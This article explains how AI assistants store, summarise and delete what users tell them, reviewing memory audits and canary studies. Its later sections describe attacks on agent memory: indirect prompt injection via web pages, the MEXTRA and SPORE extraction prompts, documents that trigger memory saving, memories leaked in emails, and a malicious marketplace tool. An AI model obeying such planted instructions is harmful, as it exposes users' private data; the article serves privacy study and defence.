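# Privacy assurances for AI models that remember users and learn from them

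## The argument that a deployed model does not learn from its users

A privacy assurance for an AI model is a provider's statement about what happens to the text that people type into it. Most such statements concern assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models, programs that compose a reply by predicting one word, or piece of a word, at a time. People use these assistants to redraft contracts and ask about symptoms, and many worry that what they type will appear in somebody else's answer. A common reply is that a deployed model does not learn from its users. This is usually true of the model itself, but many assistants now keep notes about a user from one session to the next, providers store conversations, and some companies train new versions of a model on what users did with the old one.

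### Weights, training, inference and context

A language model consists mainly of numbers, called weights or parameters, along with code that calculates with them. Training sets the numbers. In the example that OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives, the model receives the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned" and has to supply the next word. Its early guesses are close to random. The training program compares each guess with the real continuation, shifts the weights a little towards the right answer, and repeats this over millions of sentences. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, give the rule for one such shift. In slightly simpler notation it reads

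$$\theta' = \theta - \frac{\eta}{m} \Big[ \nabla L(x_1, y_1) + \cdots + \nabla L(x_m, y_m) \Big]$$

θ stands for all the weights before the step, and θ′ for the same weights after it. Each pair (x, y) is a piece of text with its correct continuation. The program handles m pairs at once, often between 32 and 1,024. The loss L measures how far the prediction was from the correct continuation. Its gradient, ∇L, is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. A piece of text can affect the weights only through an update of this kind.

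Inference, the running of a trained model to produce an answer, has no such step. The model takes the text so far and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one):

$$\Pr(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1}) = f_{\theta}(x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})$$

The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The weights θ are fixed in this formula. There is no correct answer to compare the output with, so the software computes no loss or gradient and leaves θ bit for bit unchanged. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that praising a model in a chat has no effect on its weights.

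All the model's information about a particular user therefore comes from its context, the text it receives for one answer. The context holds the conversation so far and anything the system adds, such as the provider's instructions or a document the user uploaded. A chatbot seems to follow a conversation because the application sends the earlier messages, or a summary of them, along with each new one. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) describes this as the model "being handed its notes again and again".

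### The argument in its strongest form

In March 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *ChatGPT and large language models*, a post on the risks of such tools by two of its technical directors, David C and Paul J. They addressed the common fear that a model might learn from one person's prompts and offer the information to others. They answered that a model "does not (as of writing) automatically add information from queries" to itself. The words in brackets limit the claim to how companies built these products in early 2023.

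A year later, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) made the argument in *Training is not the same as chatting*, where he told readers to think of language models as "stateless function calls". A stateless function turns an input into an output and keeps nothing from one call to the next. Every new chat starts with nothing from the user's earlier chats or anyone else's. Willison had heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT to train it, and told them they had wasted their time. He also quoted Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, who said the company ran its Claude models on tens of thousands of identical servers that load the same file, which "never changes and is immutable once loaded".

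Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models and others for business customers, also writes in its current documentation that the "models are stateless: no prompts or completions are stored in the model." A completion is the text that the model returns.

The reasoning is sound. If a user's conversation leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the output depends only on the weights and the input, then a stranger whose input contains none of that user's text cannot get that text out. No prompt can defeat this protection, and it does not depend on the model's good behaviour or on a filter, because the information is not there. The argument is also still a fair description of most products. Loomba and Leong, two lawyers, wrote in November 2026 that it is "almost never the case" that each user's chats change the underlying model.

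A user who concludes that nothing typed into an assistant can reach anyone else is assuming a good deal more than this, however. That conclusion needs four premises:

- The weights stay fixed while the model is in use.
- Nothing outside the weights carries text from one session to another.
- The provider does not train on stored conversations later.
- Nobody else can reach what the provider has stored.

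### Technical facts and policy promises

Most companies keep a model's weights fixed while people use it, but they could do otherwise, and some have. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and updated in real time from its conversations. Users corrupted it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. Google researchers have since tried more careful designs. According to Transformer, their Titans design attaches a small memory module to a frozen core model, and the module changes its weights when something unexpected comes up. Another Google design, Nested Learning, has fast layers that update immediately and slow layers that stay stable. The test model built on it had at most 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than a commercial assistant.

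A model's weights also stay fixed only until the provider replaces them. Willison wrote in 2024 that a trained model stays unchanged "sometimes for months or even years". But Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the coding company Cursor ships a version of its model retrained on user interactions as often as every five hours.

The premise that nothing else carries text between sessions is also technical, but it concerns the whole product, and it is false for many products. In the same post, Willison described ChatGPT's memory feature, which was then new. It lets the bot record a short note, such as the user's name or a preference, which the system then adds invisibly to the context of later conversations. The model is still stateless and its weights do not change, but the service as a whole now carries information from one session to the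 next. Microsoft lists several optional features in its business services that similarly save message history, retrieve it later and add it to new prompts. *Data Storage in Azure OpenAI Service* (Agustinmantaras, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, states that the base models retain nothing from standard calls, while some features of the service around them store data.

Whether stored conversations go into a later training run depends on the provider's policy, since a saved chat can serve as a training example like any other text. The user has a policy promise, which holds only as long as the provider keeps to its terms and no one forces it to break them or replaces it. The terms differ between products. Microsoft undertakes not to train generative foundation models on its customers' prompts "without your permission or instruction". OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*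 excludes business customers' data by default. For its models in general, though, OpenAI lists information from users as one of its training sources and directs those who object to an opt-out.

Companies also revise such terms. According to AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026), Apple began asking users to opt in to training on their data with iOS 27. Even Willison, who is confident that models are stateless functions, conceded that nobody could flatly tell people that ChatGPT does not train on their input.

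The last premise, that nobody else can reach the stored text, mixes the two kinds of assurance. Microsoft encrypts stored data and keeps the prompts it holds for abuse checks separated by customer. Only authorised employees may read those prompts, and only after an automated system has flagged them or found them to be part of a suspicious pattern. These technical controls give substantial protection against other customers but less against Microsoft, which operates them and decides who is authorised.

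David C and Paul J had already said most of this in their 2023 post. Directly after reassuring readers about the weights, they warned that the provider can see every query, stores them, and will "almost certainly" use them to develop the service or the model at some point. They added that stored queries might be hacked, leaked or, more likely, accidentally made public, and that a company with different views on privacy might buy the provider. They advised readers to keep sensitive information out of public chatbots.

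### Whom the data needs protecting from

Most of the worry is that other users will see what someone told the model, and fixed weights do protect against that, at least until the next training run.

Outsiders who plant content are harder to guard against, because they need no access to the model or to the victim's account. They write instructions into a web page or document and wait for somebody's assistant to read it. A language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text and may act on the planted instructions, such as by sending details from the conversation to an address the outsider controls. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and notes that the person harmed is often the user of the system. Statelessness does not prevent this theft, because it takes place within a single context.

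A query can also reveal something to the provider, its staff and its contractors, even when its wording is harmless. David C and Paul J imagine a chief executive who asks how best to lay off an employee, and point out that many small queries from one login can reveal more together than separately.

User records can also end up with a buyer of the company, a court that orders the company to hand them over, or a thief who copies its database. None of these parties gave the user any assurance, so deleting the records beforehand protects the user in a way that a promise about use cannot.

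### Extraction, membership inference and canaries

Researchers use "extraction" to mean getting a system to output private data held in its weights, memory or context. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated extraction from weights on a small scale. They added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to about five megabytes of financial news and trained a model on the result. The model had some 600,000 weights, too few to memorize the whole text. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model supplied the rest of the number. OpenAI has stated that models "do not store or retain copies" of their training data. This is true in the sense that a model contains no file of sentences, but it can still reproduce a sentence from its training data.

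A user can sometimes extract data from a model's context just by asking for it. NIST gives the example of an application that gives the model database rows for a general summary, and a user who obtains the full rows by requesting them.

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a system's training data or memory. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients in a study of a rare disease. Anyone who can tell that a person's record was in the training set learns that person's diagnosis, even if the model never outputs any of the record. In the simplest method that NIST describes, the attacker measures the model's loss on the record and guesses that it was in the training set if the loss is below a threshold, because training lowers the loss on the examples it uses.

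A canary is a unique made-up string that a tester plants in training data to see whether it can later be recovered. Carlini and colleagues planted "The random number is 281265017" and then used the trained model to score that sentence against the same sentence with other numbers in the slot. The planted number ranked first, and the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit, was about fifteen times less probable. Since the number was random, only its presence in the training data could explain its higher score. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies the method to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples.

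### One sentence on its way through a system

A user might ask an assistant to help with an email to a manager and type, "I was diagnosed with epilepsy in March, so could the June site visit wait?"

The sentence first enters the model's context. The model reads it and drafts the email, and its weights do not change. The application sends the diagnosis again with each new message in the conversation. If the user then asks for a summary of a web page, any instructions planted in that page are in the same context as the diagnosis.

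Meanwhile, the provider's servers log the exchange as readable text, usually under the user's account. The provider may keep more than one copy, such as the chat history the user can see and a sample for abuse checks, and how long it keeps each one depends on the product. The user's privacy then depends on access controls and the provider's terms.

If the assistant has persistent memory, the system may also save a note such as "has epilepsy". When the user asks for advice on renting a car months later, the system adds that note to the context, even though the user hasn't mentioned epilepsy in that conversation. The note is shorter than the user's original sentence and can be less accurate. In an example from Loomba and Leong, a user with a gluten allergy asks about sponge cake for a friend, and the system wrongly concludes that the user no longer has the allergy.

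Finally, the conversation may be used for training if the terms and the user's settings allow it. It then becomes one of the (x, y) pairs in the update formula and shifts the weights of the next version by a tiny amount. Deleting a database row can't undo that shift. A stranger who types the opening of the email might be able to recover the diagnosis, depending on how strongly the new model has memorized that sentence. Carlini and colleagues found that the usual precautions against overfitting did not prevent such memorization. Only training with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can influence the result, removed it completely, and this made the model somewhat less useful.

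A user can limit what a service keeps or learns from a conversation before typing anything. ChatGPT has separate menus for its memory and model training settings, but according to OpenAI, a "temporary chat" stays out of the chat history, creates no memories and is not used for training while it remains temporary. A diagnosis typed into such a chat still enters the model's context on OpenAI's servers, and the user has to trust OpenAI to follow its policy on history, memory and training.

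## What an assistant's memory stores, shows to the user and deletes

An assistant's memory is text about the user that a system keeps outside the model's weights. A provider can erase this text like any other database record, so a promise to delete it should be easier to keep than a promise to remove something from a trained model. But memory systems also summarise and copy what people type, so a user who deletes one copy may leave others in place.

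### How a remark becomes a memory

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes memory as a pipeline in which the system writes information to a store, retrieves some of it when the user returns, and passes it to the model, which writes the response. Companies publish few details of their pipelines, but their help pages and the data users can export suggest much the same steps.

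The system first has to choose what to save. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a version of ChatGPT in which the model makes this choice during a conversation. When a message contains something that may be useful later, the model can call a tool named "bio" to store, update or delete short notes. Claude also saves notes during chats and files them under topics, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. In 2025 OpenAI added another method to ChatGPT, called "dreaming", and in June 2026 it began rolling out a newer version. The technology site Thurrott describes dreaming as a background process that goes through the chat history and updates the memories automatically.

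Most systems then shorten the text. A system could store the sentence "I was diagnosed with epilepsy in March, so could the June site visit wait?" unchanged or reduce it to a key fact, "has epilepsy". It could also keep only a one-line summary of the session, such as "asked for help with an email about postponing a visit", which omits the diagnosis.

To find the right note later, a system can turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A small separate model calculates the numbers, and texts with related meanings get lists that point in similar directions. When the user sends a new message, the system embeds that as well and compares it with each stored note:

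$$\cos(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

Here q is the embedding of the message and m is the embedding of the note. The result, called cosine similarity, is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little to do with each other. A question about hiring a car can therefore bring up a note about epilepsy and driving, even if the question and the note share no words.

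The system adds the k highest-scoring notes to the context, where the model reads them along with the user's message. If the list of facts is short, the system can skip the search and insert the whole list every time.

By the time the user decides to delete the remark, it may be stored as a message in an old chat, a saved note and part of a summary, each with its own embedding. Deleting it completely means removing it from all of these, including the embeddings.

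### Saved facts and recall of past chats

Many assistants have two kinds of memory, and deleting a chat affects them differently. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes "saved memories" from "reference chat history". A saved memory stays in a list until someone deletes it. When the chat history setting is on, ChatGPT also draws on old conversations, and the information it derives from them changes as the system updates what seems most useful.

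Anthropic likewise offers paying users a search of their past chats in addition to Claude's memory. Microsoft says its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, keeps saved memories and details inferred from chat history in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox.

When an assistant recalls past conversations by searching old chats, deleting a chat stops it from finding that conversation. A saved fact no longer depends on the chat it came from, so it can remain after the chat is deleted. Inferred details are harder to remove, because one detail may come from several conversations and the user may not know which.

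OpenAI has been moving ChatGPT from a list of saved memories towards a broader summary that the system updates continually. Some users can switch back to the list. The summary may stay more accurate as a person's life changes, but a list makes it easier to see what a deletion removed.

### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

Dash and colleagues obtained real memories through the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people request a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. The researchers recruited 80 ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States, who requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. Each user had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use.

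The exports contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 people. In conversations that produced any memory, about one prompt in eleven led to an entry.

Users had explicitly asked for only 84 of these entries. ChatGPT created the other 96% without a command that the researchers could detect by looking for phrases such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory". They may have missed some requests, because their examples are all English and most participants lived in continental Europe. A large error is unlikely, however, because a second study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), found that 95.36% of 7,051 ChatGPT memory updates took place without a user's command.

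OpenAI discloses that ChatGPT may save useful details "without you needing to ask", which some users presumably welcome. But people who expect the memory to hold only what they asked it to save will underestimate how much it holds by a factor of more than twenty.

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label each memory entry according to the legal definitions in the GDPR. It classified 28% of the entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing data in the GDPR's special categories, which include health, religion and sexual orientation. Of the participants, 54% had at least one special-category entry, and 35% had health information in their memory. OpenAI's documentation said at the time that the system was trained not to save sensitive information unless the user asked.

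The percentages are approximate. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74% of the time on average. The true percentages could be higher or lower, but the error would have to be very large for none of the entries to be sensitive.

GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of entries. One entry recorded that the user had "a fear of failure", particularly about major career decisions. The category includes preferences, goals and plans as well as emotions and beliefs, so many of these entries are probably harmless. But it also covers statements that a list of legally sensitive data would miss. Most people would not want their employer to read about their fear of failure, even though it is not a diagnosis or a religious belief.

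According to the study, 84% of memory entries were based directly on what the user had said. The rest went beyond this or had no clear basis in the conversation. An inaccurate memory poses a different privacy problem from an accurate one, because users have no reason to look for something they never said.

Dash and colleagues also tried to protect users before anything reached the memory. They trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking, and the resulting notes were about 60% semantically similar to the real ones. They then trained the models to reword a prompt so that the sensitive fact no longer pointed to the user. This worked for more than 94% of the reworded prompts and largely preserved what the user wanted to ask. Such a tool has an advantage over deleting a memory later, because the provider never receives the link between the person and the fact.

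### Five assistants tested with invented users

Exported data can't show what a company keeps but leaves out of the export. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) investigated this from outside the companies by telling assistants facts about invented people and then trying to get the facts back. They used free accounts to test ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika in June and July 2026.

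The researchers invented two personas and gave each one 83 attributes, ranging from favourite food and home address to medical conditions, criminal records and self-harm. In about 13 conversations per persona, they used a script to ask the assistant for ordinary help with emails, finances or health questions and to mention the attributes along the way. They never asked the assistant to remember anything.

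The researchers then deleted the chat history, left the saved memory in place and checked for each attribute in three ways. They read the memory list the product showed to users, if it had one. They asked, "What do you remember about me?" They also asked about each attribute by name, telling the assistant to state the exact value if it remembered it. They counted an attribute as stored if it appeared in any of the three checks. Later they deleted the saved memory too, waited 48 hours and repeated the questions.

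The table gives the main results after ordinary chats. The first two columns of figures are shares of the 83 attributes, and the last two are shares of answers to questions about a named attribute. Two of Replika's figures, marked "about", are calculated from the averages that Jarin and colleagues report for all five products.

| Assistant | Attributes stored | Attributes in the visible list | Answers revealing the attribute, saved memory kept | Answers revealing the attribute, 48 hours after complete deletion |
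|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Replika | about 59% | 38.6% | about 26% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |

ChatGPT stored 67 of the 83 attributes (80.7%), including every one in the categories of finances, life events and harmful behaviour. Claude stored the fewest but still had all the financial ones, so even a small memory may contain the information a user would least want there. These figures are generous because an attribute counted as stored after a single correct answer. ChatGPT revealed the right attribute in only 35.0% of its answers to direct questions.

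The amount stored rose in a second round, when the script pasted in an email or document that happened to contain phrases such as "remember" and then asked for a summary or a rewrite. Copilot's share rose from 39.8% to 65.1% and Claude's from 31.3% to 47.0%. Claude had saved none of the persona's identifiers after ordinary chats, but in this round it saved half of them, including email addresses and phone numbers. These systems evidently had trouble telling a user's instruction from the same words in a document, and an outsider could exploit that weakness.

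### How much of the memory the user could see

Direct questions about named attributes revealed more of the 83 attributes than the visible lists did, by 21.2 percentage points on average and 31.3 points for ChatGPT. Copilot's list contained none of the attributes after ordinary chats, but direct questions revealed 34.9% of them.

Claude's gap was zero only because its list contained 21 attributes and its answers happened to reveal the same number. The three methods together found 26, so five were missing from the list.

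Asking the assistant for a summary did not work well either. When the script asked ChatGPT the general question, the answers covered 31.3% of the attributes, fewer than the list did. Answers could also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In one case, Copilot said it had no birth date stored when asked directly, but supplied the date in response to a more manipulative prompt. A reassuring answer is therefore weak evidence of what an assistant has stored.

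Some of what looked like a permanent hidden memory may have been information left over from deleted chats. The researchers had deleted the chats before this test, and several providers take days or weeks to clear information derived from them. The effect for the user was the same at the time, but leftover information should eventually disappear.

The products have also changed since the audit. Gemini showed users no memory list in the summer, but Google has since launched one (Ellis, 2026, *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*). Microsoft released a new Copilot app in August. Anthropic moved its users to a new memory system and let them export the old memory until 9 September, so the audit may have tested the old system.

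OpenAI says its memory summary is incomplete and can leave out minor details, as well as anything ChatGPT drew from sources the page does not list individually. Anthropic makes a stronger promise, that users can see "exactly what Claude remembers" in the settings. Only another audit could confirm that promise for the new system.

### Memories that left in an email

Jarin and colleagues also tested whether stored facts could reach other people. They used Gemini with its memory on, because it was the only one of the five that would send an email by itself in their experiments. They counted an attribute as leaked if it appeared in the delivered email but not in the conversation that led to it.

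By this measure, 31.9% of the attempts leaked the attribute in question, and 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once. The emails contained the persona's home address and mother's maiden name, and described an emergency procedure after a miscarriage. Identifiers leaked less often, at about 10%, which suggests Gemini's safeguards treated a passport number as private more readily than a medical history.

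This test shows that a memory can leave the product in an email. Once the email has arrived, neither the user nor Google can delete the recipient's copy. The prompts were adversarial or contained unintended triggers, so the result does not mean that a third of ordinary emails contain private facts.

### How far to trust the deletion results

For the deletion test, the researchers deleted all chats and saved memories using the products' own controls. After ordinary chats, ChatGPT still revealed the attribute in 26.7% of its answers to direct questions, Copilot in 23.8%, Replika in 13.4%, Claude in 0.6% and Gemini in none. ChatGPT's disclosures included a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis, the approval of a work visa and a history of estrangement from parents.

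The first doubt is that the assistants may have been guessing. To prevent this, the researchers chose attribute values that, like canaries, were rare and hard to predict. They kept only values to which GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, assigned a low probability. This works well for a nine-digit Social Security number, which is very unlikely to be guessed, but less well for attributes with only a few possible values. Sexual orientation, relationship status, alcohol use and household details were among the main things ChatGPT revealed after deletion in the round with pasted text, and an assistant could get some of these right by chance. Identifiers, the hardest to guess, leaked much less, though the assistants had also stored fewer of them.

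The researchers do not describe any test of how much guessing contributed. They could have put the same questions to new accounts that had never received the facts and subtracted the share of correct answers. Claude and Gemini serve as a partial control, because they were asked the same questions and revealed almost nothing, so the questions did not give the answers away. But assistants differ in how readily they guess. Lucky guesses can hardly explain answers such as ulcerative colitis or a visa approval, though they may have added several points to the percentages.

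The figures also vary in ways that are hard to explain. Deleting Copilot's saved memory after ordinary chats barely changed the result, from 24.8% to 23.8%, but deleting it after the pasted documents cut the result from 33.3% to 1.9%. The same feature is unlikely to vary that much when it works properly, so perhaps one deletion failed or took longer to spread through Microsoft's systems. The audit used only two personas, which is too few to tell which happened.

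A low figure also does not prove that a company has erased the data. The audit measured only what the assistants revealed, so it would miss data that an assistant kept but refused to disclose. Gemini scored zero under direct questions, but manipulative prompts drew out the attribute in 2.9% of cases. After the round with pasted documents, direct questions to Gemini succeeded 7.9% of the time. Gemini's option for deleting all memories was not available during the test, so the researchers could delete only the chats.

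The 48-hour wait is short by the providers' own standards. Anthropic promises to delete chats from its back-end systems within 30 days, and OpenAI warns that deletions take time to propagate. A fact that an assistant still reveals after two days might therefore be gone after a month. The audit is strong evidence that deleted information can remain retrievable for two days, but it does not show whether any of it remains permanently.

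Even so, a two-day delay matters to some users. Jarin and colleagues point out that several people may share an account. Someone who shares one with a violent partner and deletes a conversation about leaving needs it to be gone before the partner next opens the app.

### Why summaries leak less but are harder to delete

Chen and colleagues built their own memory system so they could inspect it and change one part at a time. They took 500 test cases from LongMemEval, a collection of long chat histories with questions about the user, and planted three canaries in each history. A typical canary was "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829". There were about 5.6 billion possible tokens, so guessing one by luck was far less likely than guessing a persona's marital status.

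They measured how useful the memory was by personalisation recall, the share of questions about the user that the assistant answered correctly. For privacy they used the adversarial extraction rate:

$$\mathrm{AER}_{\ell} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c_i \in C} \mathbf{1}\left[c_i \in r_{i,\ell}\right]$$

C is the set of canaries, and r is the assistant's reply to a probe of type ℓ. The bracket is 1 if the reply contains the canary word for word and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of canaries recovered. Each probe was a direct request for the secret, a question about what the assistant remembered about the user, or a fake developer command to print the memory.

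Google's Gemma 3 12B model revealed 73% of the canaries on average when the system stored the user's messages unchanged, and 29% when the system stored only key personal facts. Recall fell much less, from 0.57 to 0.52. The extraction rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell similarly, from 70% to 28%.

The summaries helped because they left out most of the canaries. With unchanged messages, increasing the number of retrieved passages from one to six raised recall on Gemma from 0.46 to 0.66 and extraction from 0.47 to about 0.90. With summaries, extraction stayed flat however many passages the system retrieved.

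Summarising should protect a password that someone pasted by accident better than it protects the fact that they have epilepsy. A program that looks for key personal facts is likely to keep a diagnosis but drop a session token, which contains no information about the person. The small fall in recall supports this, since it means that the summaries preserved most of what the assistant needed to know about the user.

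The deletion test, which covered 50 cases, found that deleting a canary only from the original messages did not remove it from the key-fact summaries. On Gemma, 21% of the canaries were recoverable from the summaries both before and after the deletion. On GPT-4o-mini, 22% were recoverable after it.

Each of the three remedies tested brought the recoverable share to zero on both models: rewriting the summary from the cleaned messages, deleting the canary from the summaries as well as the messages, and replacing it everywhere with a "redacted" marker. The choice of remedy made no difference, as long as it removed the canary from the summaries.

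A summary reduces extraction by discarding details, but it also creates a second copy of the details it keeps. If the system does not record which messages a summary came from, it cannot tell which summaries to change when the user deletes a message. Deleting the whole summary may not work either, because a single sentence may combine facts from the deleted message with facts the user wants to keep.

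Zero failures in 50 cases is a good result but not a guarantee. A method that failed 6% of the time would still have nearly a 5% chance of showing no failures in 50 independent cases. The canaries also made the task easier than it would be in a real product, because a program can find "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" by searching for those characters. A search for "epilepsy" would miss a note saying that the user takes medication for seizures and has given up driving. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also did not test whether deleted facts could be recovered from embeddings or from caches, which are temporary copies kept for speed.

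### What happens to the memory when a chat is deleted

According to the main providers' current help pages, a saved memory can remain after its chat is deleted, in most cases indefinitely. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that deleting a chat doesn't delete memories saved from it, so to remove the information they have to delete both and also look for it in archived chats, saved files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that a separately saved file also remains after the chat is deleted. After someone deletes a saved memory, OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

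The older version of Claude's memory, which some business customers still have, rebuilds its summary within 24 hours after a user deletes a chat, so the deleted material drops out. In the new version, memory entries are easier to inspect, but they stay when a chat expires or the user deletes it. The user has to remove them one at a time or reset the whole memory.

By default, Claude's new memory does not save information about sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics. Anthropic says the memory never saves government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks.

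Microsoft 365 Copilot keeps saved memories until the user deletes them. It removes details inferred from chats only after the user has deleted every chat that mentioned them, and this can take up to seven days. An employer's retention rules do not apply to Copilot's memory, so a company that automatically deletes chats after three months may still hold what Copilot recorded from them. In the consumer version, users must also delete saved memories and chat history separately.

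Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* tells users to delete a chat if they want its contents to stop personalising later answers. They can also edit or delete details in the new memory summary. Deleting information in a connected app, such as an email in Gmail, may take days to affect Gemini. Chats that human reviewers have already seen can remain for up to three years.

Several memory controls don't delete what is already stored. In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant less likely to bring up a topic but doesn't delete the source. Switching memory off in the consumer Copilot app stops it from saving new memories but keeps the old ones. Claude's "pause" option also keeps existing memory, while "reset" permanently deletes it.

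### What a delete button can promise

A provider can credibly promise that a deleted memory will stop appearing in the user's later chats within a stated time. To do so, its system must record where each note and summary came from, so that deleting a source also applies to everything derived from it. The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that this is feasible on a small scale, at least for text that a program can recognise. Users can hold the company to its promise if the help page gives a deadline, such as "within seven days", and names the stores it covers. Without that explanation, a "delete" button commits the company to much less than users may assume.

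Users cannot confirm for themselves that a deletion succeeded. If an assistant repeats a deleted fact, the deletion has failed or is not finished. If it says it remembers nothing, the fact may be gone, or the assistant may be withholding it. Only someone with access to the provider's systems can tell which, so users still have to rely partly on the provider's promise, even when the technology works well.

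The button also cannot recall an email that the assistant has sent, and it does not undo training that has already used the conversation. Logs still have their own retention periods.

Within the product, the most important step is to delete the note and its sources together. The note stays if the user deletes only the chat, and a system that builds its memory from past chats may write the note again if the user deletes only the note. OpenAI warns that this can happen when someone turns memory off and later back on with the old chats still in place. To remove "has epilepsy" from ChatGPT, the user has to delete the saved memory, the email draft from March, any later chat that mentions the diagnosis and the doctor's letter in the file library.

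## How other people can get at an assistant's memory

Until a user deletes a memory, its privacy depends on who else can get the system to retrieve it. Some systems keep one memory for all their users, so that an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a search engine) can reuse what worked for somebody else. Any user of such a system can therefore get at other users' memories, though people without access to the system can't. Commercial assistants generally keep a separate memory for each account, which keeps other users out unless they can log in to that account.

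Many assistants that keep a separate memory for each user also read web pages or call tools that other companies run. Other users still can't search that memory, but whoever wrote the page or runs the tool may be able to plant instructions that make the assistant send out the memory's contents.

### Memory that many users share

In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) attacked two agents that each share one memory across users. EHRAgent writes and runs code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records, and RAP shops in a simulated online store. Both save each request with its solution. When a new request arrives, they retrieve the most similar old ones as examples, so one person's request can end up in the context of another person's session.

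The attacker in this study could only send requests and watch what the agent did. They knew roughly what the agent was for but could not see its code, weights or memory. In the attack, called MEXTRA, they asked the agent to output the examples it had retrieved, in a form it could produce, instead of doing its normal task. GPT-4 wrote 30 variations of the request for each agent.

If each of n requests retrieves k stored queries, an attacker can recover at most n × k of them. MEXTRA sent each agent 30 requests, so the limit was 120 queries for EHRAgent, which retrieves four at a time, and 90 for RAP, which retrieves three. It recovered 50 different queries from EHRAgent and 26 from RAP, out of 200 stored in each. The agents revealed nearly all the queries they retrieved, but similar requests kept retrieving the same records, so the 30 requests retrieved only 55 different queries from EHRAgent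 and 27 from RAP.

The number of queries recovered also depended on the size of the memory and on how the agent searched it. The agent used either edit distance, which counts the character changes needed to turn one text into another, or cosine similarity, which compares meanings. The table shows the number recovered with 30 requests.

| Agent and search method | 50 stored | 200 stored | 500 stored |
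|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, edit distance | 31 | 50 | 59 |
| EHRAgent, cosine similarity | 14 | 20 | 24 |
| RAP, edit distance | 23 | 46 | 63 |
| RAP, cosine similarity | 18 | 26 | 34 |

Larger memories leaked more records but a smaller share of them. When EHRAgent searched by edit distance, it leaked 62% of the records in a memory of 50 but only 12% in a memory of 500. Retrieving more examples per request increased the leakage. Searching by meaning reduced it, but an attacker who works out that the agent searches this way can make it retrieve more records by mentioning a different topic in each request. With 50 such requests, the number of different stored queries that RAP retrieved rose from 35 to 84, although it did not output all of them.

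Later attacks are less repetitive. *ADAM* (2026) chooses its queries during the attack, based on the distribution of the stored data and on entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

Newer models often refuse a plain request for private data but can still leak it to a less direct attack, so a provider that tests a model with only one attack can wrongly conclude that it is safe. In *SPORE*, Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026) put secrets such as bank account numbers into the context of several models and gave each attack five attempts. MEXTRA extracted none of the secrets from Claude Opus 4.6 and 54% from GPT-5.4. Their own attack, SPORE, gets the model to output a disguised version of the secret, from which the attacker works out a short list of candidates. A list of at most 20 candidates contained the right one for 80% of the secrets on Claude Opus 4.6 and 94% on GPT-5.4.

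### Memory kept separate for each user

A system isolates users by labelling every record with its owner's identifier and searching only the records of the account making the request. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their agents did not isolate users and that doing so would limit the attack. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI, Anthropic and the memory software supplier Mem0 all isolate memory by user.

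This filter defeats MEXTRA for the same reason that fixed weights protect one user's chat from another user. The victim's records never enter the attacker's context, so even a clever prompt can retrieve only the attacker's own notes. The protection still depends on the login and the code that applies the filter working correctly.

### Tools and web pages that reach a separate memory

Gao and colleagues looked for a way around the separation without breaking it. Their attacker builds a tool, such as a weather service, and offers it on a public marketplace. After people have connected it to their agents, the attacker changes what the tool sends back. The attacker can also open an ordinary account to practise on, but can't see the victim's memory, the model's weights or its instructions.

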